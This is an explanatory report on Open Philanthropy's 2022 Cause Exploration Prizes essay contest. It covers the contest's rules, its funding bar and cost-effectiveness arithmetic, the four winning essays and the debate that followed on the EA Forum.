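# Open Philanthropy's Cause Exploration Prizes and the crowdsourced search for new causes

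## What was the contest, and how did it work?

The Cause Exploration Prizes were an essay contest the grantmaker Open Philanthropy held in the summer of 2022. Almost any adult could enter, by proposing a problem the organisation should start funding work on or by answering one of a few research questions its staff had set. The prize money totalled up to $120,000. *Cause Exploration Prizes*, Smith's announcement of the results, reports more than 150 good-faith submissions, meaning entries that met the contest's minimum standards. Four of them won major prizes.

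Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which assesses global health charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving and said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The contest served its global health and wellbeing portfolio, the part of its giving that aims to improve the health, incomes and welfare of people and animals now.

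### How the staff searched for causes

Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) calls the choice of field the most important decision a philanthropist makes. The paper calls these fields causes. A cause is the area around one problem or opportunity, in which a funder must build expertise and contacts to make good grants. Preventing pandemics is one example, and making global aid larger and more effective is another. Causes are this broad because committing to one usually means several years of grants and a full-time specialist to make them. Many donors choose a field because of something in their own lives, and only then think hard about where the money should go.

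Open Philanthropy's staff compare causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), tractability (how far money can help) and neglectedness (how little others, especially other large philanthropists, are doing). The South Asian air quality programme, launched in 2022, did well on all three. According to Open Philanthropy's *Health* page for entrants, air pollution in the region accounts for nearly 3% of the world's disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs (one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death). Funding for the area was less than $10 million a year, and staff had found several plausible grants that looked cost-effective enough to make.

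Open Philanthropy has described its in-house search as a series of stages. Staff kept a long list of causes they had come across in conversations, reading and other foundations' work. They gave promising causes a shallow investigation, in which they talked to a few experts, read background material, and worked out how large the problem was, what a funder could do and who was already working on it. If a cause still looked good, they did a medium-depth investigation, with many more conversations, an extensive literature review and sometimes a few "learning grants" to see what there was to fund. The aim was to decide whether the area had enough good grant opportunities to justify looking for a program officer to run it. If Open Philanthropy couldn't find the right person, it was prepared to stay out of the area.

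The staff have looked into hundreds of causes this way since 2012, from traffic safety to geomagnetic storms. In *Open Philanthropy’s Cause Exploration Prizes*, the announcement of May 25, Gertler and Smith (2022) explained that they were also asking outsiders because they believed many excellent grantmaking ideas were still out there "even after a decade of research". Open Philanthropy probably also needed more ideas because it had more money to give. Six months earlier, it had reported that its available assets had grown, that it expected most of the portfolio's medium-term growth to come from new causes, and that its search had covered "only a small part of the conceptual space".

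The contest was still a change of approach for Open Philanthropy. In an earlier essay, *Key questions about philanthropy, part 2*, its staff had guessed that refining one's priorities and networking often bring higher returns than an open-ended grant application process. The contest gave winners a prize rather than a budget, but as with grant applications, someone had to read the submissions.

Gertler and Smith hoped the contest would turn up new causes and funding strategies, improve Open Philanthropy's thinking on how to measure impact, and find people who might later work there. The recruiting aim probably explains why the top four winners of the main prizes were invited to San Francisco, with their time and travel paid, to present their work to the cause prioritization team. That team investigated new causes for the portfolio and, according to a later Open Philanthropy job advertisement,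 ran the contest with support from that summer's interns.

### What a new cause had to beat

Entrants had to consider Open Philanthropy's funding bar, the minimum good per dollar it expects from a grant. *Open Prompt* gives this bar as a "1,000x social return on investment".

At the time, Open Philanthropy used a framework from November 2021 that measured benefits against the value of one extra dollar to a person with an income of $50,000 a year, roughly US GDP per head when Open Philanthropy adopted the system. The framework assumed that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so a 1% raise is worth the same to everybody, and a dollar is worth 100 times more to someone with one-hundredth of the income. A 1% raise for a person on $50,000 is $500, so a 1% raise for 100 people, rich or poor, counted as $50,000. This was the framework's basic unit of income gain (one natural-log unit). Averting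 one DALY counted as two of these units, or $100,000.

The return is the value of the benefits divided by the cost, so for a programme that only improves health the bar works out as

1,000 = $100,000 ÷ cost per DALY averted, which gives a cost of $100 per DALY.

The 2021 post's opening example uses the older valuation of $50,000 per DALY, which the post then doubles. An entrant who skimmed the post could have taken the figure to be $50 instead.

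Open Philanthropy also compared its bar with cash transfers. The charity GiveDirectly gives money to households about 100 times poorer than someone earning $50,000 a year, so a dollar donated to it scores very roughly 100x after overheads. This puts the bar at about ten times cash transfers. The multiple is somewhat different on GiveWell's scale. Open Philanthropy estimated that programmes GiveWell rated at seven to eight times cash scored 900x to 1,100x in its own units, partly because it put more weight on health relative to income than GiveWell did.

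For example, GiveWell estimates that spending $100,000 on a vitamin A programme in Kenya averts 14 child deaths and raises incomes by 500 log units.

- If each child's death counts as about 51 DALYs, a figure Open Philanthropy derived from GiveWell's moral weights, the deaths averted come to some 714 DALYs, worth about $71 million.
- The income gains add 500 × $50,000, or $25 million.
- The total of $96 million, divided by the $100,000 spent, is a return of about 960x.

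Open Philanthropy's own figure was 977x. A programme that GiveWell rated as seven times as cost-effective as cash transfers was therefore almost exactly at the bar, and a new cause had to offer potential grants at least that good.

Open Philanthropy was not confident that the bar, or the rough estimates it compared with the bar, were "even within a factor of 2 of correct", so the difference between an essay that promised 900x and one that promised 1,200x was almost meaningless. According to Berger and Oehlsen's *Our planned allocation to GiveWell’s recommendations*, the bar rose from roughly 1,100x to 1,200x in July 2022 to slightly over 2,000x in 2023. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) put it back at about 1,000x.

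### The questions

The open prompt was "What new cause area should Open Philanthropy consider funding?" The staff hoped for more answers to it than to any other prompt and advised anyone who was unsure to choose it. They interpreted "new" broadly, so entrants could propose a new approach to a problem that Open Philanthropy already worked on. Proposals to help animals also belonged under this prompt.

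The remaining prompts covered health, development and worldview investigations. One health question was about global funding pools, such as the Global Fund against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, through which rich countries' governments pay for work in poorer ones. Entrants were to propose another such pool, perhaps for blood pressure drugs, safe water or free school meals, and sketch how it would lend or grant money. The second health question was which sources of pollution in low- and lower-middle-income countries do the most harm to health that a funder could do something about. The staff ruled out lead and fine particles in the air because they considered themselves well informed on both.

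On its *Development* page, Open Philanthropy asked by what percentage incomes in poorer countries rise when the rich world's GDP rises by 1%. The answer would affect how much a funder focused on global poverty should value growth and macroeconomic policy in a country like the United States. The staff knew of no direct estimate and warned that this prompt, unlike most of the others, might need original work with data.

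The worldview questions applied across causes. One was how to count benefits other than health and income. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that entered the contest, took this to cover the effects of injustice, discrimination, empowerment and freedom. It also mentions a second worldview prompt, on indirect or second-order effects. An answer to either could change the order of the causes already on the list but would not add a new one.

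Open Philanthropy had done some of the searching itself when it wrote the set questions, because it chose the topics and excluded the parts it already knew. This affects how far the contest counts as crowdsourcing, since the essay that won the top prize, Stewart's *Cause exploration prize* (2022), answered the set question on pollution rather than the open question.

### Rules and prize money

Open Philanthropy told readers in its *Rules & FAQs* that they were "almost certainly eligible" and needed no PhD or expertise. The contest was closed to people under 18, to staff and their families or housemates, to people in countries under US sanctions, and to residents or nationals of Puerto Rico, Quebec and anywhere else that bans such contests. Each person could submit up to three entries, alone or with co-authors, and co-authors would split any prize equally.

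An essay could run to 5,000 words, excluding reasonable footnotes and references, and could include one supporting spreadsheet. A good-faith submission had to address a prompt directly and engage critically with the academic literature, and the staff expected at least 3,000 words. They barred plagiarism, text generated by AI or other software, and work that had already appeared in public, such as on a blog or preprint server, because they wanted to reward new writing. They allowed unpublished work but warned that academic research would probably need reshaping for a funder.

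Every good-faith submission appeared on the EA Forum, the effective altruism community's online forum, under a pseudonym or anonymously if the author preferred. Entrants could post there themselves and send in the link. They could also publish a draft there, revise it in response to comments before submitting, and ask Open Philanthropy's staff for feedback. These rules are unusually relaxed for a contest, and they suit the aim of getting the best possible essay on a cause better than the aim of comparing the unaided ability of possible recruits.

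The original deadline was August 4, 2022. On July 28, Open Philanthropy extended it to August 11. It expected to award the prizes by September 9.

| Award | Number | Each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prize | 1 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Second prizes | 3 | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| Honorable mentions | 20 | $500 | $10,000 |
| Participation awards | up to 200 | $200 | $40,000 |
| All awards | up to 224 | | $120,000 |

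More than half the money went to four essays. Most other entrants could expect only $200 for at least 3,000 words of researched argument, though that award was nearly guaranteed for the first 200 good-faith submissions. The contest could have cost up to $120,000. With a little over 150 good-faith submissions, 24 of them in line for larger awards, the participation awards would have cost around $26,000 and the whole contest around $106,000. That is very little for a portfolio whose planned grants soon afterwards exceeded $300 million a year, and the staff time spent reading may well have been the larger expense.

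### What the guidance asked for

The essays were meant to be working documents. In its *Guidance*, Open Philanthropy told entrants to write for its chief executive, a smart reader with a baseline knowledge of the field who would otherwise depend on the essay. Entrants could use bullet points, informal language and any citation style. Open Philanthropy discouraged promotional writing and encouraged entrants to point out where their evidence or analysis was weakest. As a model, it offered a shallow investigation of civil conflict reduction by staff member Lauren Gilbert. These instructions favoured people who could explain a decision to a generalist over specialists writing for one another.

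Entrants had to estimate the size of their problem and the cost-effectiveness of their remedy, usually with a back-of-the-envelope calculation based on a few stated assumptions. When a reader raised the concern that this would exclude research and lobbying, where success is uncertain, Open Philanthropy replied that such proposals were eligible, that authors could take costs from comparable projects and the odds of success from comparable attempts, and that wide uncertainty was acceptable if the reasoning was transparent. This gave authors considerable discretion, since the choice of comparison can change the estimate a lot.

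The staff also suggested including a couple of example grants, in the form "I'd fund grantee X to do Y". Writing one forces an author to get from a large problem to specific work that a grant could pay for. But the grantee could be hypothetical, so an essay could meet the request without showing that anyone existed who could do the work. A closing list of open questions was meant to show where the author had stopped and where a staff member might continue.

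Open Philanthropy told entrants to rely on desk research and not to approach people working in the field with questions, which set the entries apart from the staff's own investigations. It gave no reason beyond calling desk research sufficient. It may have wanted to spare specialists a summer of emails from contestants, and the rule also put entrants without contacts in the field on the same footing as those with them. The restriction mattered less for importance, which published statistics go a long way towards settling, than for the other two tests. People learn mostly by asking whether a government would cooperate, which organisations could absorb more money and what other funders are privately planning, and a staff shallow investigation began with those conversations. So even a very good entry covered only part of the first in-house stage, and Open Philanthropy would still have had to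 hold those conversations itself.

Finally, the staff asked authors to submit their essays even if they concluded that their cause fell short of the bar, and kept those essays eligible for every prize. A well-argued essay against a cause saves a funder from investigating it later. The policy also gave authors a little less reason to inflate their estimates, although those hoping to win the $25,000 top prize might still have doubted that a contest for new causes would award it to an essay advising against one.

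## Which entries won, and how strong were their arguments?

Smith gave the top prize to Ben Stewart, for an essay on pesticides that may lower children's intelligence, and the second prizes to essays on violence against women and girls, sickle cell disease and shareholder activism. Open Philanthropy had offered to consider essays that advised against their own cause, but none of these four major winners did so. Stewart stated his results as multiples of cash transfers, which makes them easy to compare with the funding bar. Readers have to convert the other entries' results themselves, and the converted results sometimes look weak.

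### Organophosphate pesticides

Organophosphates are a common class of insecticide. High doses poison people by blocking an enzyme that nerves need, but Stewart was concerned with much lower doses before birth. Pregnant women in farming areas take in the chemicals from food, spray drift and field work. Stewart argued that this slightly lowers the IQ of a great many children, and that governments in poorer countries could prevent some of the loss by banning the insecticides. The European Union has banned 26 of the 41 organophosphates, while Bangladesh and Nigeria have banned five each and the Philippines two.

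The human evidence starts with three American studies that followed children from before birth. *Seven-Year Neurodevelopmental Scores and Prenatal Exposure to Chlorpyrifos, a Common Agricultural Pesticide* (Rauh, Arunajadai and colleagues, 2011) measured the organophosphate chlorpyrifos in the umbilical cord blood of 265 New York children. For each standard deviation increase in exposure, IQ at age seven was 1.4% lower and working memory was 2.8% lower. The working memory result is fairly solid. The IQ result is barely statistically significant in one of the study's two models and narrowly misses significance in the other. In addition, 43% of the children had levels too low to detect.

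*Prenatal Exposure to Organophosphate Pesticides and IQ in 7-Year-Old Children* (Bouchard, Chevrier and colleagues, 2011) studied farmworker families in California. Children's IQ was 5.6 points lower for each tenfold increase in pesticide breakdown products in their mother's urine during pregnancy. Stewart's essay gives 5.3, which is the study's figure for verbal comprehension. The study found no consistent link between IQ and exposure after birth, which fits Stewart's focus on pregnancy. But the body clears these chemicals within days, so two urine samples give only a rough measure of exposure over nine months.

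*Prenatal Exposure to Organophosphates, Paraoxonase 1, and Cognitive Development in Childhood* (Engel, Wetmur and colleagues, 2011) reports much messier results. Among 169 New York children aged six to nine, higher exposure went with lower perceptual reasoning scores mainly where the mother carried a particular variant of a gene involved in breaking down the pesticides. At 12 months, higher exposure went with lower scores among black and Hispanic children but higher scores among white children. That analysis included only 38 white children, and it's hard to see why a neurotoxin would help them, so chance or unmeasured differences between families probably explain some of the pattern.

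Specialists have mostly accepted that there is a real effect. Gray and Lawler (2011), in *Strength in Numbers*, compared the seven-point gap between the most and least exposed fifths of the Californian children to the effect of raising blood lead from 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre. In the European Food Safety Authority's *Statement on the available outcomes of the human health assessment* (2019), most of the experts thought some of the cohort studies added to the evidence that chlorpyrifos harms the developing human brain. More recently, *Brain Abnormalities in Children Exposed Prenatally to the Pesticide Chlorpyrifos* linked higher prenatal exposure to altered brain structure and poorer motor skills in 270 young people. Much of this evidence is about chlorpyrifos, though, while Stewart thought a ban on the whole class of pesticides it belongs to might be justified.

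The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. David Bellinger pooled the two urine studies, which covered 498 children in total, and estimated a loss of 4.25 IQ points for a tenfold increase in exposure. Stewart used this estimate and assumed that rural women in the Philippines, Bangladesh and Nigeria had exposures like those measured in rural Thailand, but called Nigeria the least certain case.

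Stewart estimated that a hypothetical $450,000 programme to get the pesticides regulated in the Philippines would do 42 times as much good as giving the money to GiveDirectly. The estimates for Bangladesh and Nigeria were 90 and 66 times. The funding bar is roughly ten times, which the Philippine programme would reach if it cut exposure by only 1.35%. In the model, the benefit rises in proportion to the cut, so the 42x estimate assumes a cut of a little under 6%. With a 4% cut, the programme would still meet the bar if it cost about three times as much, or $1.3 million.

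A 4% cut sounds easy, but on Bellinger's estimate it would raise an exposed child's IQ by less than 0.08 points (4.25 × log₁₀(1 ÷ 0.96)). The case depends on multiplying that by a very large number of births and by a value per IQ point that Stewart took from GiveWell and admitted not having examined.

Stewart was open about all this and listed seven "good reasons to think I'm wrong", including the small number of children behind the effect size and the length of the causal chain. A grant has to produce bans, the bans have to reduce use, lower use has to reduce pregnant women's exposure, and the children then have to develop better, earn more and live better lives. If each of these six steps is 90% likely, the whole chain is 0.9⁶, or 53%, likely. That may be too high, because GiveWell had put the chance of getting pesticides deregistered to prevent suicides at 30% to 60% in several Asian countries.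 Using that range for the first step and leaving the others at 90% gives 18% to 35%. Stewart's model already includes some discounts of this kind, so applying the whole reduction to the 42x would double-count them.

The main objection came from Tony Senanayake, who had commented on a draft. Stewart posted the criticism on the EA Forum after winning, explaining that there had been no time to incorporate it properly. Senanayake argued that cheap insecticides raise yields and incomes for farmers, who make up much of the population in poor countries and most of the poor. People in India move to badly polluted cities to find work, which suggests that they would accept some harm to their health for a better income. Senanayake wanted the estimate discounted for this, and wanted someone to ask the farmers. He also said that Sri Lanka's move to "green agriculture" had contributed to its food shortages.

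The Sri Lankan comparison is loose, because Stewart had cited earlier bans on particular pesticides there. Stewart had also noted that bans aimed at preventing suicide don't seem to have reduced yields, and had applied a heavier discount than GiveWell used for such bans. But the central objection is a good one, because a small loss of income across millions of farms could cancel a benefit estimated from hundredths of an IQ point across millions of children, and Stewart had not estimated that loss. Stewart told a reader in Tanzania that yields, alternatives and regulation all needed much more work. The reader replied that farmers there already used alternatives, apparently at comparable value for money.

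The entry was also close to Open Philanthropy's existing work, even though the prize was for new causes. Stewart answered the set question on pollution, which excluded lead, by looking for other chemicals that, like lead, damage the developing brain. Stewart thought the Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention was well placed to do the work, and Open Philanthropy had already given the Centre $7 million on GiveWell's recommendation.

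Stewart's other, less conventional proposal was to spend $10 million a year for 20 years to identify unknown neurotoxins a decade sooner. Stewart estimates that this would be over 40 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, but also that it would need a 25% chance of working to reach ten times. The 40x figure therefore assumes that the programme is certain to succeed.

### Violence against women and girls

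In *New cause area* (2022), Akhil Bansal, a doctor, recommended after about 20 hours' research that funders work to prevent violence against women and girls. Nearly a third of women and girls aged 15 or over have experienced violence from a partner or sexual violence from someone else. Partner violence alone accounts for 8.5 million DALYs and 68,500 deaths a year. Bansal concluded that screening patients for abuse and supporting survivors were unlikely to be cost-effective for a new funder, but that preventing violence before it starts might be.

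The evidence for prevention was three randomised trials of community programmes.

- In Ghana, local action teams worked to change attitudes to violence and offered couples counselling, at $52 per DALY averted.
- In Ethiopia, men, women and couples attended discussions built around the traditional coffee ceremony. The cost was $194 for each year free from partner violence, which Bansal converted to about $78 per DALY.
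- In Uganda, activists, marriage counsellors and drama groups ran plays and conversations in their communities. This cost $460 per violence-free year, or $184 per DALY.

The Ghanaian and Ethiopian programmes meet the bar of $100 per DALY, but the Ugandan one, at roughly 540x, does not. Bansal guessed that counting economic and social benefits would make the programmes two to five times better, which would be enough for the Ugandan programme to meet it. But one reader pointed out that most health programmes have benefits that DALYs miss, such as the happiness of parents whose children don't get malaria.

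The same trials can imply much lower returns. A reader noticed that $194 per violence-free year and $78 per DALY imply that one such year is worth about 2.5 DALYs, and asked whether this made partner violence worse than death. Bansal replied that preventing a year of violence also prevents deaths and disabilities that last for many years afterwards. This is reasonable, but the essay doesn't show the model, and the estimated returns depend heavily on it. If a violence-free year were worth one DALY, the Ethiopian programme would return about 515x and the Ugandan one about 217x.

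The Ethiopian figure of $194 also depends on counting the whole community. For the people who attended the workshops, the cost was $2,726 per violence-free year, or about $1,100 per DALY on Bansal's conversion. Nearly all of the programme's apparent value therefore comes from changes among neighbours who didn't attend. A programme about social norms should produce such changes, but a funder would want to see them repeated elsewhere before paying for the programme at scale.

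Another reader asked how this compared with leading charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation. Bansal replied that there hadn't been time for a robust analysis and wasn't comfortable making a direct comparison with so little certainty. Bansal still thought $50 to $80 per DALY was a reasonable estimate, though that range leaves out the Ugandan trial. The essay also predicts that further work would be unlikely to change the conclusion much. That seems too confident, because its open questions include whether the programmes would work outside sub-Saharan Africa and whether they might provoke a backlash. The British government was already spending £46 million over seven years to scale up similar programmes, but Bansal thought that still left other places and programmes to fund.

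### Sickle cell disease

The entry *Sickle Cell Disease* (2022) is anonymous. Its author had worked in global health for more than ten years and was working for an organisation interested in the topic.

Sickle cell disease is an inherited condition that deforms red blood cells. About 300,000 babies a year are born with it, three-quarters of them in sub-Saharan Africa. According to the author, 50% to 90% of affected African children die before the age of five, which amounts to between 112,500 and 202,500 deaths a year in the region. Most of these children die of malaria, severe anaemia or bacterial infections, so the author warned that it may not be fair to attribute every death to sickle cell disease alone.

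Preventive penicillin, vaccines and teaching parents the danger signs can save most affected children, but only if someone diagnoses the disease early. Diagnosis used to require a laboratory, but health workers can now use a rapid test that costs as little as $2 and gives a result in minutes. In Jamaica, where screening and early care are established, deaths before the age of ten fell from 17.6% to 1.8% of affected children. No country in sub-Saharan Africa had a national newborn screening programme, and one foundation estimated that the world spent just $20 million on the disease in 2018. This entry is probably the strongest of the four on tractability and neglectedness.

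The cost estimate is weaker. The author relied on a 2016 model of screening and treatment in 24 African countries, which gave an average of $184 per DALY, and called this highly cost-effective. That may be true by the standards of most health ministries, but the figure misses Open Philanthropy's bar when converted at $100,000 per DALY.

| Programme | Cost per DALY averted | Return |
|---|---|---|
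| Violence prevention, Ghana | $52 | 1,920x |
| Violence prevention, Ethiopia | $78 | 1,280x |
| Violence prevention, Uganda | $184 | 540x |
| Sickle cell screening and treatment, Democratic Republic of Congo | $150 | 670x |
| Sickle cell screening and treatment, Nigeria | $157 | 640x |
| Sickle cell screening and treatment, average of 24 countries | $184 | 540x |

The author estimated that the new rapid tests would make screening 30% cheaper than the $9.90 per child assumed in the 2016 model. Screening was $312 million of the programme's $514 million annual cost, so this saving would cut the total by only 18% and bring the average down to about $150 per DALY. To get the average just under $100, the entire cost of screening a child, including staff time, would have to fall to about $2. The programme might still reach the bar in the worst-affected countries if bulk orders lowered prices, but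 the essay doesn't show that it would. The author also couldn't reliably estimate the cost of caring for the survivors as adults.

On the forum, one reader objected that sickle cell disease is entirely preventable, because prospective parents could be tested for the gene and carriers could use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) to choose an embryo without the disease. The reader argued that any strategy should therefore widen access to IVF in poor countries. Another reader called this "a pretty bold claim" and asked whether it could be cheaper than testing newborns. The first reader cited a study of Huntington's disease, was not sure whether a similar study existed for sickle cell, and argued that eradicating a disease must be cheaper in the long run than treating it with increasingly expensive therapies.

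Evidence on sickle cell did appear a year later, when *Screening during IVF for inherited diseases greatly reduces costs of care* (Flynn, 2023) reported a Stanford finding that IVF with embryo testing can save hundreds of thousands of dollars in treatment costs. But IVF saves that money only where patients would otherwise get expensive treatment. In a country where most affected children die without a diagnosis, little is spent on treatment, so a $2 test and a supply of penicillin look like a much better buy.

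Another reader worried that curing sickle cell traits would increase malaria deaths, because carrying one copy of the gene protects against malaria. The reply was that only people with two copies have the disease, so preventing it would leave carriers and their protection in place. In any case, the entry proposed treating children, which would not change their genes.

### Shareholder activism

Scott Behmer's *Shareholder activism* (2022) is about a method more than a problem. Behmer proposed that foundations use the shares they already own to press companies for change, whereas charities usually apply pressure from outside, with protests and boycotts. A shareholder first asks management for a change. If management refuses, the shareholder can put forward resolutions or rival board candidates and campaign for other shareholders' votes. This contest, called a proxy fight, costs the shareholder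 around $2 million and the company around $4 million, so managers often settle to avoid one.

Behmer gave several reasons why this might work better than a boycott. Customers may not care about the issue, or may have no alternative, as with a local electricity monopoly. A shareholder who wouldn't donate a dollar alone may vote for a policy that costs every shareholder a dollar, because the vote commits all the others too. A proxy fight also threatens the directors' jobs, which they may care about more than the company profits threatened by a boycott.

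The best evidence came from a campaign that New York City's pension system began in 2014. Researchers estimated that the campaign cut the targeted companies' carbon emissions by 7% without a significant effect on their share prices. The record on animal welfare was much poorer. The well-known activist investor Carl Icahn had recently won only 1.8% of the vote in a campaign over McDonald's welfare standards.

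To estimate the cost per ton of carbon dioxide, Behmer started from the targeted companies' share of American emissions, about 1.65 billion tons a year. A 7% cut is 115 million tons. Behmer allowed $8 million a year for proxy fights and guessed $10 million for research and meetings, partly because one activist hedge fund, Engine No. 1, had only 28 employees. The result is

($10 million + $8 million) ÷ 115 million tons ≈ $0.16 per ton,

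which the main text rounds to $0.2. The climate charities that Founders Pledge recommended came out at between $0.10 and $1 per ton.

Behmer warned that these figures could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and the assumption that investors lose nothing is especially fragile. A study can find no significant fall in share prices even if there was one. The New York system had over $100 billion in assets. If the campaign had cost a fund of that size 0.1% a year in returns, the cost would have risen to about $1 per ton, the top of the Founders Pledge range. Behmer also estimated $0.6 per ton for Engine No. 1's successful fight with Exxon, but that calculation reuses the 7% from New York, so it isn't an independent check. The essay doesn't compare its estimates with Open Philanthropy's own bar. At $0.16 per ton, a return of 1,000x would require each ton averted to be worth $160.

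The sharpest dispute in the comments was over fiduciary duty, the legal obligation of people who manage other people's money to act in their interests. Behmer had written that it was "not a meaningful barrier". A commenter, Sanjay, agreed for wealthy individuals but not for pension funds, where some trustees don't know what the law allows and others use it as an excuse to do nothing. Behmer conceded that his conclusion was wrong and suggested saying instead that fiduciary duty is an obstacle that could raise costs significantly but not prohibitively. Sanjay accepted this with small changes. The concession matters because an activist with a tiny stake needs the big funds' votes. Sanjay added that Engine No. 1 had won those votes by arguing about profit, which makes it a less encouraging precedent for causes that would cost shareholders money.

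Another reader doubted that a foundation could afford the shares. Engine No. 1 held only 0.02% of Exxon, but that was worth about $77 million. Behmer replied that a foundation with $10 billion in an index fund would already own about 0.025% of every large American company. The latest figure he could find for Good Ventures was $3.4 billion in 2020, which would give it less than 0.01%. A proxy fight requires no minimum holding, so a stake that small doesn't rule the idea out, but Behmer was guessing when he said that Good Ventures had enough. He asked for $6,000 of his prize to go to a charity, according to Open Philanthropy's grant record.

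### The honorable mentions

The 20 honorable mentions covered a much wider range of topics. Many were about health: maternal morbidity, family planning, infertility services, training health workers to prevent newborn deaths, bipolar disorders, tobacco harm reduction, and cleaner indoor air to reduce respiratory infections. Two concerned animals (farmed animal welfare in sub-Saharan Africa, and research and development for animal advocacy) and two concerned climate change (adaptation in low-income countries, and extreme heat in South Asia). Others proposed international educational migration, research and development in the social and behavioural sciences, and better quality control in science. Entries on how rich countries' growth spills over to poor ones and on measuring benefits by people's own reports of their wellbeing took up questions the staff had set. The rest were about war between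 the United States and China, the safer development of neurotechnology, "developmental cognitive neuroepidemiology", and genes that let some people manage on little sleep. Smith wrote that the winning and commended entries had engaged well with the prompts and helped the staff understand the issues. He added that the staff had not investigated every claim, and that a prize did not mean they endorsed an entry's claims or arguments as correct.

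## How did entrants and forum readers respond?

Most of the public response appeared in the comments under the results, and most of it was warm. Readers thanked Open Philanthropy for the contest and said they had enjoyed the range of entries. One suggested that the EA Forum hold a permanent competition for new causes, with annual awards. Another, who was helping to organise a session of short talks in London that October, invited entrants to present their ideas there. The complaints were about how the judges had made their choices and, on another thread, how much work the contest had taken.

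### Who took part

One commenter said the $200 participation awards had "really helped level the playing field", and had heard from a couple of people who might not have entered without them. This evidence is second-hand, but it's easy to believe. Wildeford (2022), in *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk*, pointed out that people can't gamble their own finances on a good average payoff, and that many have no savings to live on while they work towards a prize. Wildeford recommended spreading the money over many small awards and praised this contest's honorable mentions for doing so.

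Small awards don't help everyone. A reader, Kirsten, replied to Wildeford that the risk to reputation and self-esteem from publishing something really poor outweighed the chance of winning. Kirsten had entered one private contest and probably no public ones. Open Philanthropy let entrants publish anonymously, which protects their reputation but not their self-esteem. Another reader, Jakob, noted that publicity can also attract people, because someone without much of a reputation may want the status more than the money.

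A commenter on the results was struck by how new the recognised authors were to the forum. Of the 26 whose joining date was visible, the median joining year was 2021, and only three had been posting for more than five years. Of the 20 whose sex the commenter could easily guess from their names, nine were women.

The median joining year of 2021 is weaker evidence that the contest reached outsiders than it looks. At least half of these authors had joined the Effective Altruism Forum by the end of that year, months before Open Philanthropy announced the contest. Some of the rest may have joined only because every entry had to appear there. The commenter gave no median for the forum as a whole or for the entrants who won nothing, so it isn't clear that the recognised authors were unusually new. Someone new to the forum can also have long experience elsewhere, as the sickle cell essay's author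 did.

New authors may also think much like old ones, and Open Philanthropy's guidance encouraged them to. Anyone with a different idea of what makes a cause worth funding had to express it in terms of importance, tractability and neglectedness. The entries still varied widely, and included proposals for jhana meditation (a practice of deep concentration), radio adverts against cousin marriage, and work on "demographic collapse", which forum users voted down to a score of −21. None of these three won anything, although the judges commended the equally unusual essay on genes for short sleep.

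Research on commercial contests gives some support to the hope that outsiders will do well. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010), in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website offering cash prizes. The companies' own scientists had tried and failed to solve most of them, and outsiders solved 49. Among 320 solvers who answered a survey, those who placed the problem further from their own expertise were more likely to win, by 3.3% for each step on a seven-point scale. That effect is small and statistically uncertain, and it weakened when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams. Women also did better than men. Seven of the 32 women in the survey had won, compared with 32 of the 288 men. But few of the solvers were amateurs, as 65% had PhDs. Jeppesen and Lakhani also stress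 that this kind of search needs clear criteria for a solution. Chemists can test whether a chemical stays stable, but a funder's staff have to judge whether a cause is promising, and they may find an argument more convincing when it resembles their own.

### How the judges chose

Siebe Rozendal asked for feedback on an essay about long Covid that had not won a prize. Smith replied that the staff didn't have the capacity to comment on every submission, and that many useful entries had not won prizes. Rozendal accepted this but asked for public feedback on the top four, or even just the winner. Rozendal found it odd that a competition of this size gave no specific reasons for its choices. Reasons would let entrants compare their work with the winners' and learn from it, and Rozendal thought giving them was part of treating participants with respect. Rozendal welcomed the $200 but did not consider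 it a substitute for this feedback.

This complaint is fair, because the announcement praised the recognised entries only in general terms that would fit many essays that won nothing. Writing a paragraph on each of four winners would have taken perhaps a day, and it would have shown future proposers what the funder found persuasive. The omission also makes the results harder to interpret, because Stewart may have won for the pesticide proposal, for being candid about its weaknesses, or for searching through a whole class of chemicals.

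Jon Servello, who had entered an essay on tuberculosis, suspected that the judges had used unannounced criteria. He believed that tuberculosis met or exceeded the published ones and wondered whether popularity on the forum had also counted. Ten days before the results, Wildeford had warned of this kind of disappointment, in which organisers wrongly think they have explained what they want, and judges then assess entrants' good work in a way the entrants didn't expect.

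Smith told Servello that "blind, independent review" had dominated the selection and offered to follow up privately on tuberculosis. Those words ordinarily mean that reviewers didn't see the authors' names and scored each essay before hearing one another's opinions. The blinding can't have been perfect. Entries were on a public forum throughout the judging, many under their authors' real names, and staff may have commented on some drafts. A reviewer who followed the forum could easily have recognised Bansal's essay, which had been there since early June and drew 61 comments. Smith also didn't say in the reply how many people read each entry, how they scored it or who made the final decision.

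Smith hoped to say more about the "nuts and bolts" of the process before the end of 2022, but no such account seems to have appeared in the forum's list of contest posts or among the later posts that link to the results.

### The prediction market and the forum's votes

Servello's suspicion came from a comparison that Austin Chen of the prediction platform Manifold had posted under the results. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out only if a particular event happens. If a share that would pay $1 trades at 13 cents, the traders collectively think the event has about a 13% chance.

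Manifold found 151 submissions on the forum and ran a market on whether each would win a first or second prize. Traders used the site's play money, and the 20 who made the most profit shared $1,000. With four major prizes, each entry started with a 4 in 151 chance, or 2.6%. Manifold described the tournament as practice for a future system for investing in charitable projects. It also told traders to consider what others would think Open Philanthropy would like, so the prices were not meant to measure quality alone. The markets were small. Accrue, a site that tracks prediction markets, lists nine of them, with 11 to 24 traders each and last prices of 15% or less.

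The market's favourite was Stewart's essay, which did win the top prize, and Bansal's was fourth. Nobody had bet in favour of the sickle cell or shareholder activism essays. Karma, the score that forum readers' votes give a post, did about as well:

| | Market's top ten | Karma's top ten | Ten entries picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major winners | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| All recognised entries | 7 | 9 | 1.6 |

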